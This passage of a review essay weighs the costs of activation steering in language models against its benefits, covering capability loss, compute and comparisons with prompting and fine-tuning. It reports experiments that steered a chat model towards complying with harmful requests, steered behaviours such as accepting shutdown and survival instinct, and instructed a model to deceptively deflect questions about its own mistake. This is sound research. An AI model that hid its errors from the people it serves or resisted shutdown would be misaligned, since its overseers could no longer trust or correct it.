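Wolf and colleagues steered the pretrained version of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 towards refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements, and steered the chat version the opposite way. They used PCA to find each steering vector from 128 contrast pairs. They scored the replies to 100 harmful instructions or 100 racist statements, then applied the same vectors while each model answered MMLU questions on international law, medical genetics and school computer science.

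In all four cases, increasing the steering strength to 2.5 moved the behaviour score from negative to positive along an S-shaped curve. The probability of a correct MMLU answer was highest at a strength near zero and fell in both directions, though Wolf and colleagues call the loss at 2.5 "still not too great". Performance on a set of programming problems also peaked at a strength near zero. Wolf and colleagues repeated the behaviour and MMLU tests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

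These curves support the theory less than they appear to, because Wolf and colleagues chose the constants to fit them. Any smooth curve looks like a parabola close to its peak and like a straight line over a short stretch where it is rising. Weak steering would therefore produce a linear gain in the behaviour and a quadratic loss in capability under almost any theory in which the unsteered model is near its best. For harmful requests, the model always gave its most likely reply, so the response to each request switched at its own threshold of steering strength. The smooth curve came from averaging over 100 requests.

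Wolf and colleagues' direct check of the randomness assumption is more informative. They recorded how steering changed the logits of the ten most likely tokens relative to the correct one, and found roughly normal noise whose spread grew in proportion to $r$. From this noise they estimated $c$ at 0.1 to 0.4, while the fitted curves gave 0.33 to 0.66. These ranges barely overlap, and doubling $c$ quadruples the predicted loss, so random noise seems to explain some of the loss but perhaps not all of it. The estimates of the constant for the gain differ more, at 0.1 to 0.4 when measured directly and 0.5 to 3 when fitted. Wolf and colleagues attribute this difference to measuring the constant over too broad a range of strengths.

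### Cheap at first, expensive later

Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering at strength $r$ improves the target behaviour by $0.2r$ and reduces capability by $0.05r^2$, in units that a developer values equally.

| Strength $r$ | Gain | Loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 0.0875 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
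| 5 | 1.00 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

The net benefit of steering peaks at $r = 2$ and falls to zero at $r = 4$. Between those strengths, steering still helps overall, but any further increase does more harm than good.

Dung and Mai could point to the top row, where the loss is an eighth of the gain, and halving the strength would halve that fraction. A critic could point to the bottom row. Both would be using the same formula, so they disagree about how strong useful interventions need to be. A developer who wants slightly more candid answers may need a gain of only 0.1. One who needs a model almost never to deceive may need 0.8, and would lose as much in capability. Whether steering is worthwhile also depends on how much the developer values capability. If every unit of loss counts double, the best strength falls to 1 and the net benefit reaches zero at 2.

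### The same trade-off in other models and methods

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found a similar pattern by another route. They treat steering, low-rank adapters and fine-tuning of a single layer as versions of one operation:

$$h' = (W + m\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m\,\Delta b)$$

Here $h$ is the input to a layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, and $m$ scales the intervention. Fine-tuning the layer changes both $W$ and $b$, an adapter changes only $W$, and a steering vector changes only $b$. Xu and colleagues varied $m$ in the open models Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a personality test and two sets of open-ended tasks. Each question had two matched answers, one expressing the target concept and the other its opposite. They measured preference as the log-odds of the first answer against the second, and utility as the log-odds that the model gives either answer instead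 of something else.

For all three methods, preference rose almost linearly with small pushes and then levelled off, while utility was highest near $m = 0$ and declined on both sides. Wolf and colleagues had suggested that fine-tuning should preserve helpfulness better because it takes many small steps on several behaviours instead of one large step in a single direction. The similar curves don't refute this, because Xu and colleagues scaled finished updates up and down, which is not how developers normally fine-tune, and because methods with similar curves can still lose different amounts of utility for the same gain in preference.

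Their explanation for the loss is also different. Training prepares the later layers for activations from a limited region of the space, which Xu and colleagues call the activation manifold. A large push takes the activation outside that region, and the later layers then handle it less reliably. They model reliability as

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

where $L$ and $p$ set how quickly it declines. This curve is again quadratic near its peak, but the peak $m_0$ need not be at zero. Utility did sometimes rise slightly under a small push, so a little steering may occasionally be better than free.

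The curves fit the data closely, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.95 in most cases, but the formula has separate constants for positive and negative pushes, which makes a close fit easier to achieve. Predicting results on new questions with constants fitted to other questions was a harder test. For steering vectors, the utility predictions reached an $R^2$ of at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases and 0.37 in the other. These predictions were poor for fine-tuned layers in Qwen, and some were worse than predicting the average every time.

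Xu and colleagues confirmed the shape of the trade-off, at least for steering, but they did not measure the kind of performance loss that matters to Dung and Mai. Their utility measure covers only the steered task, and it would give a lower score to an equally good answer in different words.

They also found that the choice of vector matters a great deal. On Gemma, the difference of means raised accuracy on the personality test only from 50 to 53 per cent, while vectors trained by gradient descent reached 97 to 99 per cent. One of these, trained with an objective designed to protect utility, scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.06 for the difference of means. A better direction can evidently change behaviour more for the same loss of capability, though having to train it makes the method less simple.

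*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies a much simpler mathematical model, in which each concept is a separate set of tokens. As the steering strength increases, most tokens of the target concept become more likely, peak and then decline, until a few dominate. Other tokens peak earlier, which leaves a range of strengths at which the model favours the concept but still uses varied words. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions. The peaks also occur at different strengths for different prompts, so any fixed strength will be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

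### When even a small push has a price

The first-order effects in Wolf and colleagues' theory cancel only if the push is random relative to the unrelated task. If the steering direction overlaps with a direction that the task uses, performance on the task will also fall or rise in proportion to $r$. Something similar happened with values in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026). As the researchers steered the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 more strongly towards one value, the spillover onto other values grew roughly in proportion to the intended effect. In the illustration above, an extra loss of $0.04r$ would reduce the best strength from 2 to 1.6. More importantly, even the smallest push would then lose a fifth of what it gained.

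Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, builds a theory on such overlaps. Let $v$ be a safety direction of length one, and let $c_i$ be the direction, also of length one, in which changing the activation improves task $i$ fastest. The tax rate for that task is

$$\tau_i = (v \cdot c_i)^2$$

For several tasks together, the tax rate $\tau$ is the squared length of the part of $v$ that lies in the space their directions span. An overlap of 0.3 gives a tax rate of 0.09. A developer can avoid the first-order loss by removing the overlapping part and steering along what remains. This preserves a fraction $\sqrt{1 - \tau}$ of the safety gain, or about 95 per cent at a tax rate of 0.09.

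However, squaring the overlap discards its sign. Under Young's definitions, a push along $v$ improves any task whose direction overlaps positively with it, and only a negative overlap causes a loss. The tax rate is therefore better understood as a measure of how closely safety and capability are tied than of how much capability a developer loses.

Young divides the total rate into two parts:

$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}$$

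The first part, $\tau_0$, comes from the data. For example, persuasive and manipulative writing may both depend on modelling what a reader believes, in which case a larger model would not separate them. The second part comes from superposition. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/d$, so $m'$ capabilities unrelated to safety add about $m'/d$. For 100 such capabilities, this is 0.024 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.006 in 16,384.

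This partly supports Dung and Mai's optimism about more capable models. If the number of unrelated capabilities grows more slowly than the dimension, their contribution to the tax shrinks towards zero. If it grows in proportion to the dimension, scaling brings no improvement. The part of the tax fixed by the data remains in either case. A model can also become more capable through further training without getting wider, and the formula then gives no reason to expect a lower tax. Young's analysis covers only small changes, not the quadratic loss from stronger steering.

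Young ran no experiments but proposes to test the theory by measuring each task's tax rate across a family of models of different sizes. A rate that falls as dimension increases would come from superposition, while one that levels off would come from the data. Some earlier results fit the theory. For example, a training method that avoids capability directions reduced scores by less than 1 per cent on most benchmarks, with exceptions in mathematics and coding. Young does not count these results as evidence, because many other theories would fit them too.

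### What would decide between the two positions

If Dung and Mai are right, steering strongly enough to change the behaviour should leave scores on unrelated tasks almost unchanged, on long problems as well as multiple-choice questions. If useful strengths lie on the steep part of Wolf and colleagues' curve, scores should fall noticeably at those strengths, and doubling the strength should roughly quadruple the loss until scores approach chance. An overlap of the kind Young describes would instead lower scores on particular tasks, starting at the smallest strengths.

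To distinguish these possibilities, an experiment has to measure behaviour and capability at the same steering strength. The capability loss doesn't show how much capability must be given up to change the behaviour if the steering is too weak to change it or much stronger than necessary. For more capable models, the relevant comparison is the loss at the strength that produces the same change in behaviour, rather than at the same coefficient.

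## What it costs to build and run

Dung and Mai call representation engineering low-cost but give no figure. Any loss of capability aside, the method requires examples, computing time and human labour. The simplest version needs little of each. But prompting and low-rank fine-tuning also need few resources, and some of the more effective versions of steering need considerably more.

### Building one intervention

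To make the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 more honest by adding a difference of means at run time, a developer first needs contrast pairs. The developer can write them by hand, take them from an existing dataset or have another model generate them. Wehner and colleagues warn that generated pairs can carry the other model's biases and errors into the direction. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 write 72 pairs for each of 500 concepts, so producing the pairs need not take much labour. Someone should still check that the two sides of each pair differ only in the intended way.

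The developer then runs the 144 texts through the model. A forward pass, in which the model processes text without learning from it, takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If each text has 200 tokens, the total is

$$144 \times 200 \times 2 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \approx 4 \times 10^{14}$$

operations, which a current data-centre GPU can do in a few seconds. The same passes produce activations at every layer, so computing a direction for each of the 32 layers takes only some extra averaging.

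Choosing the layer and the strength takes much more computation, because the developer has to generate and score text at each setting. Yang and colleagues tried 14 strengths for most steering methods, all at one layer, with ten prompts per concept and answers of up to 128 tokens. Trying 14 strengths at all 32 layers would mean 448 settings and up to about 570,000 generated tokens per concept, some twenty times as many as the original texts contain. Having a model grade each answer on three scales, as they did, would add more than 13,000 gradings.

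Few developers would search this exhaustively. Wehner and colleagues report that steering works best in the middle layers for many concepts, and a developer can choose a layer before varying the strength. Some search is still usually necessary. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) say in *Beyond Steering Vector* that having to tune the strength for each concept limits the practical use of earlier methods.

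Finally, the developer has to test the intervention on new prompts and unrelated tasks. Yang and colleagues' tests of side effects can generate about 48,000 tokens at a single steering strength, and they ran the more demanding tests on only 50 of their 500 concepts. Most of the tests had 20 questions per concept, which is reasonable for an average over many concepts. But a developer checking one intervention might need about 2,400 questions to measure accuracy to within two percentage points. Showing that an intervention does little harm can therefore take more resources than building it.

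### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Fine-tuning adds a backward pass, which calculates how each trained weight should change. This takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, or about the same amount if most weights are frozen. Yang and colleagues trained low-rank adapters for 24 rounds on the 72 positive texts, and did full fine-tuning for 8 rounds. By this estimate, training the adapters took about 24 times as much computation as the 144 forward passes, and full fine-tuning took about 12 times as much.

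Full fine-tuning comes out lower only because it ran for fewer rounds. It needs far more memory because the usual optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. Each new behaviour also produces another full copy of the model, which takes up about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, compared with 8 kilobytes for a steering vector. Yang and colleagues limited full fine-tuning to 20 concepts to save computation.

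| Route | Examples in Yang and colleagues' tests | Computation to build, before any search | Added computation per generated token | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | One request to write the prompt | About 0.2 to 1.6% for 50 to 400 tokens | Text only |
| Run-time steering, difference of means | 144 | 1 (baseline) | Too little to measure | Activations |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 72 | About 24 | None once merged | Weights |
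| Full fine-tuning | 72 | About 12, with much more memory | None | Weights |

A factor of 24 makes little difference in absolute terms, because 24 times a few seconds is a minute or two. Searching all 448 settings would also bring the computation for steering close to that for training one adapter. Training has its own settings to search, such as the learning rate, so steering probably keeps some advantage. That advantage seems unlikely to matter much to a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

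Access matters more to outsiders. Anyone who can send text to a model can prompt it, but steering requires software that reads and changes activations as the model runs. Companies with closed models don't usually let customers do this, although some have offered fine-tuning as a service. Dung and Mai have in mind developers who own the weights and so don't face this obstacle.

### How many examples each method needs

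Yang and colleagues also measured how much of a method's effect remains when it has fewer examples. They graded answers from 0 to 2 on expression of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency, and combined the grades into one score by taking their harmonic mean. If $\Delta O_n$ is the improvement in that score with $n$ labelled texts, then

$$\text{sample efficiency} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta O_n}{\Delta O_{144}}$$

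They tried 6, 12, 36 and 72 example texts. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the difference of means and HyperSteer both kept a relatively large share of their effect with only a few examples. HyperSteer uses a separate network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept. Low-rank adapters and several trained forms of steering needed more examples to approach their full effect. These trained forms included A-PSR, which learns how strongly to push at each token, and FLAS, which Jin and colleagues propose.

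HyperSteer's result is partly due to earlier training on many other concepts, which the count of examples for a new concept doesn't include. Dividing by the full effect also hides how large that effect was. Yang and colleagues' results with 24 texts, averaged over five different selections, give a better idea of what a developer can achieve with a small amount of data. The last column below comes from a separate English-language test with all 144 texts, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

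| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Improvement with 24 texts | Improvement with 144 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| A-PSR | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| HyperSteer | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Difference of means | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| FLAS | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Low-rank adapter | 0.09 | 0.69 |

The difference of means kept about 60 per cent of its effect and the adapter about 14 per cent, which fits the claim that simple steering needs little data. But with the same 24 texts, A-PSR improved the score more than four times as much as the difference of means did, and a prompt improved it even more without any texts.

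On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the adapter improved the score by 0.39 with 24 texts, while the difference of means improved it by only 0.03. The two adapter runs used different learning rates, so model size may not explain the reversal. Yang and colleagues also used the full data to choose each method's strength, which a developer with only a handful of examples could not do.

### The cost of each generated token

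In *On representation steering* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu objects to papers that claim steering adds very little overhead without measuring that overhead or comparing it with a simple prompt's. Wu calculates the extra memory and computation for a 7-billion-parameter model, assuming that every method works about equally well.

A prompt takes up memory because the model stores intermediate results for every token in its context to avoid recomputing them. A 100-token steering prompt adds about 2.5 per cent to this store when the context is 4,096 tokens long, and a smaller share as the context grows. Wu estimates that a steering vector adds about 0.02 per cent to memory and 0.0002 per cent to computation. Using a vector instead of a prompt therefore brings a small saving, but the developer has to keep extra files and build steering into the software that runs the model.

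Wu's formula, table and text give different values for the extra computation a prompt causes, but all are below 2 per cent. That limit is about right for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For every new token, each of its layers performs about 405 million operations on its weights, plus about 16,000 for each earlier token it attends to. A 400-token prompt therefore adds 6.6 million operations to the 405 million, or 1.6 per cent. The model must also process the prompt before answering, but an operator who uses the same prompt for everyone can store the result and reuse it.

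So low cost alone is a poor reason to prefer a vector to a prompt. Wu thinks robustness is a better reason, because a user's text can override a prompt. He cites RePS, a trained form of steering that resisted attacks that defeated prompts telling a model to avoid a concept. Robustness could justify the extra work if safety depends on users being unable to switch off the intervention.

Several papers from 2026 provide the measurements that Wu's essay lacks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three steering methods on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The unsteered model took 60.88 milliseconds per token, and the times for the unsteered model and the three steered versions were all within 0.67 milliseconds of each other. One steered version was faster than the unsteered model, so the differences were probably noise. Memory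 use rose by 0.3 gigabytes out of 142. The experiment generated one answer at a time, so it did not test whether steering slows down commercial services, which usually process many requests together.

In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), three steering methods for a robot-control model differed by at most 1.2 milliseconds per call, even though one used a matrix and the others added a vector. The measured delay came from the software hook that interrupts the model to change its activations. For simple interventions like these, improving that software would save more time than simplifying the arithmetic.

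### Versions that cost more

Zou and colleagues' contrast vectors are an exception because every question needs two extra passes through the model, so answering takes up to three times the usual computation. Wehner and colleagues list the absence of extra inference steps as an advantage of all control methods, but elsewhere in the same survey they say contrast vectors need additional forward passes for every input. The extra computation matters because contrast vectors improved truthfulness far more than the fixed vector, which needs less computation.

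The steering module in *SteerVLM* (2025), built for a model that handles images and text, needs an extra forward pass to record the unsteered activations. GPU time rose from 137 to 372 milliseconds in an unoptimised implementation, and running the two passes in parallel might reduce the delay. The method in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) ranks the model's layers after reading each prompt, which delays the first token. This delay matters less for longer answers.

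A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to split activations into a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. A developer can use one of these features as a steering direction, but someone must first train the autoencoder, which Wehner and colleagues say takes much larger datasets than finding a single direction. They add that training may not produce a feature for the concept the developer wants. Training an autoencoder is easier to justify if many people use it, as with the public autoencoders for Gemma-2 that Yang and colleagues used.

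Steering can take little extra compute. In *Dr. No* (2026), steering with a sparse autoencoder raised the time for a small batch of image questions from 839 to 847 milliseconds, a difference smaller than the variation between rounds. Steering also used half a gibibyte more memory, mostly to hold the autoencoder.

FLAS and HyperSteer also shift computation into earlier training. For FLAS, Jin and colleagues trained a module with 255 million parameters for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, using about 16,000 concepts and up to 80,000 training steps. Each base model needs its own module. Once trained, the module can steer towards a new concept from a written description, without new examples or tuning of the steering strength. By Jin and colleagues' count, HyperSteer's network has more than 26 times as many parameters as theirs. Both networks are large additions to a method that was appealing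 because it only added a vector.

### Whether it counts as fine-tuning

Run-time steering is not fine-tuning, because the weights stay fixed and removing the vector restores the original model exactly. Nor does every change to the weights amount to fine-tuning. Wehner and colleagues describe a method that edits a weight matrix directly so that it can no longer write along a chosen direction $v$ of length one:

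$$W' = W - v v^{\top} W$$

This makes projection permanent without any training.

Vectors trained by gradient descent are harder to classify. Training them leaves the original weights frozen, but so does training a low-rank adapter, which is usually called fine-tuning. Wehner and colleagues sensibly place methods that train a few added parameters to produce desired outputs on a spectrum between representation engineering and fine-tuning.

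Dung and Mai describe the method as including both adding contrast vectors and training circuit-breaker models, so "a low-cost fine-tuning procedure" is too narrow. "Low-cost" is still a fair description of the trained versions if training an adapter counts as using little compute. But these versions can't be built with a few seconds of forward passes, as simple steering can, and training them has no obvious compute advantage over ordinary low-rank fine-tuning.

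## How much capability run-time steering loses

In October 2025, Dung and Mai wrote that they saw no evidence of a significant loss of performance, and the best-known papers on steering supported this view. In 2023, Rimsky and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, a version of the difference of means in which each contrast pair is one question with two opposite answers. They reported only a minimal loss of capability. A year later, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests, and reported that removing it had little effect on other abilities. Wolf and colleagues' curves suggested a loss, but they did not think it was large at the strengths they tried.

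Simple steering does clearly worse on the more demanding tests researchers have run since. Some newer methods avoid much of the damage, apparently because they have little effect on unrelated text.

### Steering within a fixed budget

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, asked how much steering is possible if a developer accepts a loss of capability of at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj tested contrastive activation addition on four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and one each from Mistral and Qwen. The seven behaviours were sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks), refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction or shutdown, a survival instinct, a preference for short-term reward, and cooperation with other AI systems. Raj steered each behaviour up and down in every model, for a total of 56 cases.

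Raj computed the vectors from one set of examples and chose the layer using another. After a quick scan of every layer, Raj tested nine neighbouring layers at strengths from −2 to 2 and, without considering capability, chose the one where steering changed the behaviour most in both directions combined.

It did decide the strength. Raj measured how each strength changed a model's accuracy on MMLU, on school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and on a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene (HellaSwag). A strength $\alpha$ was allowed only if

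$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the budget and $L_k$ is a 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy on test $k$. In other words, Raj had to be fairly confident that accuracy had not fallen by more than the budget on any of the three tests. From the allowed strengths, Raj took the one that changed the behaviour most. If none was both allowed and useful, the choice was zero, which means no steering.

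Raj then froze the settings and tested them on new examples of the behaviour and new exam questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still moved in the intended direction, with a lower confidence bound above zero, and all three accuracy bounds were again within the budget. Raj did not replace settings that failed. The retest matters because a search over many strengths tends to pick settings that looked harmless on the first set of questions by luck.

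| Budget | Chose no steering | Steered | Passed the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 |

Steering changed the behaviours reliably. Across all the distinct settings, it moved the probability of the targeted answer by 12.5 points on the examples used for selection and 12.4 points on new ones. At the 1-point budget, the behaviour still changed in 23 of the 24 steered cases, so nearly all the failures came from lost capability. Four of Mistral's five settings passed at that budget, and none of Llama 2's three did. At the 3-point budget, however, Mistral had the worst record, with 8 passes out of 14, and Qwen had the best, with 12.

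The result at 1 point looks worse for steering than it is. Suppose that steering changes whether 4 per cent of 1,500 answers are correct, but makes as many right as it makes wrong. The true loss is zero. The standard error of the measured change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{1500}} \approx 0.005$$

or half a point, so the lower confidence bound lies about one point below the measured change. Such a setting would fail a 1-point budget about half the time on that test alone, and it has to pass three. Raj acknowledges that cautious confidence bounds may explain part of the low pass rate. The 15 failures therefore don't show that steering cost more than a point in each of those cases, only that 1,500 questions could not rule it out.

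With a 3-point limit, the same uncertainty matters much less, and about three quarters of the settings passed. This result is fairly favourable to Dung and Mai, since it means a developer can usually shift one of these behaviours moderately and lose less than three points on multiple-choice tests.

### What the protected tests missed

Raj also ran two tests that had not been used to choose the strengths. Both used the settings from the 3-point budget, including those that had failed the retest.

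On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, steering lowered accuracy by 10.24 points on average. This figure is rough because Raj used only 64 questions, so each one counts for more than 1.5 points, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Every case also used the same 64 questions, so averaging over cases removes less noise than it would with different questions each time. But accuracy tended to fall further under stronger steering in all four models, which would be surprising if the losses were only noise. Raj scored the final number flexibly, so the losses were not simply due to steered models writing their answers in the wrong format.

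The other test was perplexity on ordinary human text, which rose by 6.63 per cent on average, equivalent to a rise from 8 to about 8.5. This estimate is much more precise because it uses over 32,000 predicted tokens per model. The rise in perplexity was closely correlated with the strength of the push, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean identical orderings).

One plausible reason for the gap between the exam questions and the word problems is that Raj steers every token of the answer, which is a single letter on MMLU but may be a hundred tokens or more in arithmetic. This may also partly explain the early reports of negligible losses, if they relied mainly on questions with one-letter answers.

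Multiple-choice tests can also overstate the benefit of steering. Raj had the models write free-form answers to 24 prompts each for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, and a GPT-5.6 model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
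| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy responded as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal slightly reduced it, and steering against hallucination slightly increased it. Some of these differences are small, and Raj did not check the scores against human judgements. Still, the settings that stay within the 3-point budget may be too weak, or wrong, for the free text that users read. If a developer has to steer harder to affect that text, the model loses more capability than Raj measured.

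In free text, Llama 3.1 also sometimes failed to stop writing when steered, which a multiple-choice test could not detect. Seven of its 24 answers were still unfinished after 4,096 tokens when it was steered away from refusal, as were 5 of 24 when it was steered towards hallucination. Raj excluded these answers before scoring.

### Twenty-three methods against a prompt

Contrastive activation addition is one of the simplest forms of steering, so a more elaborate method might do the same job with less damage. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, including steering, low-rank adapters, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompt. Their evaluation suite, SteerScope, has 15 metrics. One measures how strongly the model expresses the target concept, eleven measure side effects, and three cover how a method depends on its training data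 and whether it still works in other languages.

Six of the eleven side-effect metrics concern capability or the quality of the text: relevance to the request, fluency, MMLU, language understanding, easy mathematics problems, and obedience to exact instructions. The other five concern truthfulness, social bias, jailbreaks and needless refusals. Yang and colleagues express each loss as a share of that metric's full range and take a plain average:

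$$\text{composite} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{\text{loss on metric } j}{\text{range of metric } j}$$

A composite of 0.10 means that the model got worse by ten percentage points on the average metric.

With its learned strengths, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one. Its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, an average loss of 11 or 12 percentage points. That is hard to call insignificant, though the average covers safety as well as capability. Yang and colleagues also chose the strength that gave the best combination of expression, relevance and fluency, not the one that did the least harm elsewhere.

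They then compared every method with a prompt that another model had written for the concept. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without also having larger side effects, and at the prompt's level of expression, the prompt had smaller side effects than steering. Steering can still be useful, because A-PSR reached levels of expression that the prompt did not, and a developer can turn a steering vector up or down.

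An average of eleven metrics depends on their weights, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When all weightings were equally likely, the prompt kept its rank in more than 99.8 per cent of draws on both models. When nearly all the weight fell on a few metrics, it kept its rank in 89 per cent of draws on the smaller model and 92 per cent on the larger. A developer who cares about only one or two abilities may therefore find a steering method that beats the prompt.

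The methods also differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table lists gains and losses from tests in English on the smaller model, measured on scales from 0 to 2. The last two columns show the combined loss of relevance and fluency divided by the gain in concept expression.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss per point gained (2B) | Loss per point gained (9B) |
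|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Low-rank adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The difference of means is the easiest method to build, but it has the worst trade-off here. On both models, it reduced relevance and fluency by more than it increased the concept score. A-PSR did far better, so using a crude direction at a uniform strength causes much of the loss. On the larger model, the adapter lost more per point gained than A-PSR did, so changing the weights instead of the activations does not guarantee a smaller loss.

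These losses are larger than a safety intervention would cause. Most of the concepts are topics or features of text unrelated to the user's request, and the instructions for writing the prompts asked for the concept even where it seemed out of place. An answer about cooking has to lose some relevance if it keeps bringing up the target topic, but it can be honest without losing any. Because this problem affects every method in the table, the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

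Losses also grew when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. On the smaller model, the difference of means added as much of the concept as in English, but its losses of relevance and fluency both more than doubled, to about 0.6 each. The prompt's loss of relevance also rose, from 0.11 to 0.20. A developer who tests only in the language of the contrast pairs may miss much of the loss.

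Weak steering occasionally improved the smaller model's MMLU score, and the gain disappeared or became a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the direction. Random disturbance would not produce this pattern. The pattern suggests that some concept directions overlap with directions the model uses to answer questions, as in Young's theory.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

The best evidence for Dung and Mai's view comes from methods that steer only some tokens. A fixed vector steers every token, including those that need no correction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares it with two methods that check each token before steering.

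The researchers used system prompts, an operator's standing instructions to a model, to instruct the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to behave badly. In the honesty tests, the model played an agent that had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and was instructed to deflect questions about it. In the compassion tests, it was instructed to be dismissive towards people in distress. Steering had to restore honesty or compassion while these instructions stayed in place.

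From 50 scenarios, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell good activations from bad ones. It provides a direction $\hat v$ of length one and a threshold $m$, the score at which its verdict changes. Every token has a score $\rho = h \cdot \hat v$. The two selective methods do nothing if the score is at or above the threshold. If it is below, one moves the token to a fixed target score $s$:

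$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v$$

The other reflects it across the threshold, as if in a mirror:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat v$$

Take a threshold of 0 and three tokens with scores of −3, −0.1 and 2. The table gives their scores after steering.

| Method | From −3 | From −0.1 | From 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed push of 4 | 1 | 3.9 | 6 |
| Target score of 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Mirror, $\alpha = 1$ | 3 | 0.1 | 2 |

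The fixed push moves the token at 2 even though it needed no correction, while both selective methods leave it alone. The target method moves the token at −0.1 by 4.1, but the mirror method moves it by only 0.2, because its corrections are smaller for tokens closer to the threshold.

A language model then scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the target behaviour and for coherence.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
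|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good instructions, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Bad instructions, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Fixed push | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Target score | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

All three methods undid most of the damage, but the mirror method recovered only a little over half of the lost honesty. The coherence scores partly reflect selection, because the researchers considered only settings that kept at least 90 per cent of the original coherence.

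The researchers measured capability separately, on MMLU, general requests (AlpacaEval) and short conversations (MT-Bench). The fixed push lowered performance on all three tests at the strengths they had chosen, and at higher strengths performance collapsed. The mirror method preserved capability best. The target method also preserved capability in the compassion tests, but in the honesty tests it did so only on a second model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, not on Llama.

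The target method failed on Llama because the activations for ordinary text, such as exam questions, scored near or below the honesty threshold. The method therefore classified them as dishonest and moved them a long way. The mirror method would have moved them too, but only slightly if they were close to the threshold. Selective steering loses little capability as long as unrelated text scores above the threshold or near it.

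Some of the mirror method's advantage on honesty may come from steering less strongly. It raised the honesty score by 38 points, against 53 for the target method, and a weaker fixed push would presumably also have done less harm. The compassion results are more convincing, because the mirror method scored only 7 points lower than the fixed push on compassion and 8 points higher on coherence.

The gap widened in longer conversations. Over ten turns with a distressed user, coherence declined under the fixed push but held up under both selective methods. The fixed push also made the model repeat itself most, and at high strengths it lengthened compassionate replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Tests limited to single replies at moderate strengths would not have shown these effects.

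The selective settings also had a large effect outside the researchers' own scenarios. On MASK, a standard test of honesty, the mirror method raised Llama's score from 53.6 to 75.5 per cent, and the target method raised it to 81.2. The researchers also tested steering in Among Us, a game in which impostors have to lie to the other players to win. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49 per cent to 80 with the mirror method and 95 with the target method. The impostors became much worse at the game, as intended, so how much useful capability a model loses when steered towards honesty depends on whether a developer wants it to do anything that requires deception.

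### Rotating instead of pushing

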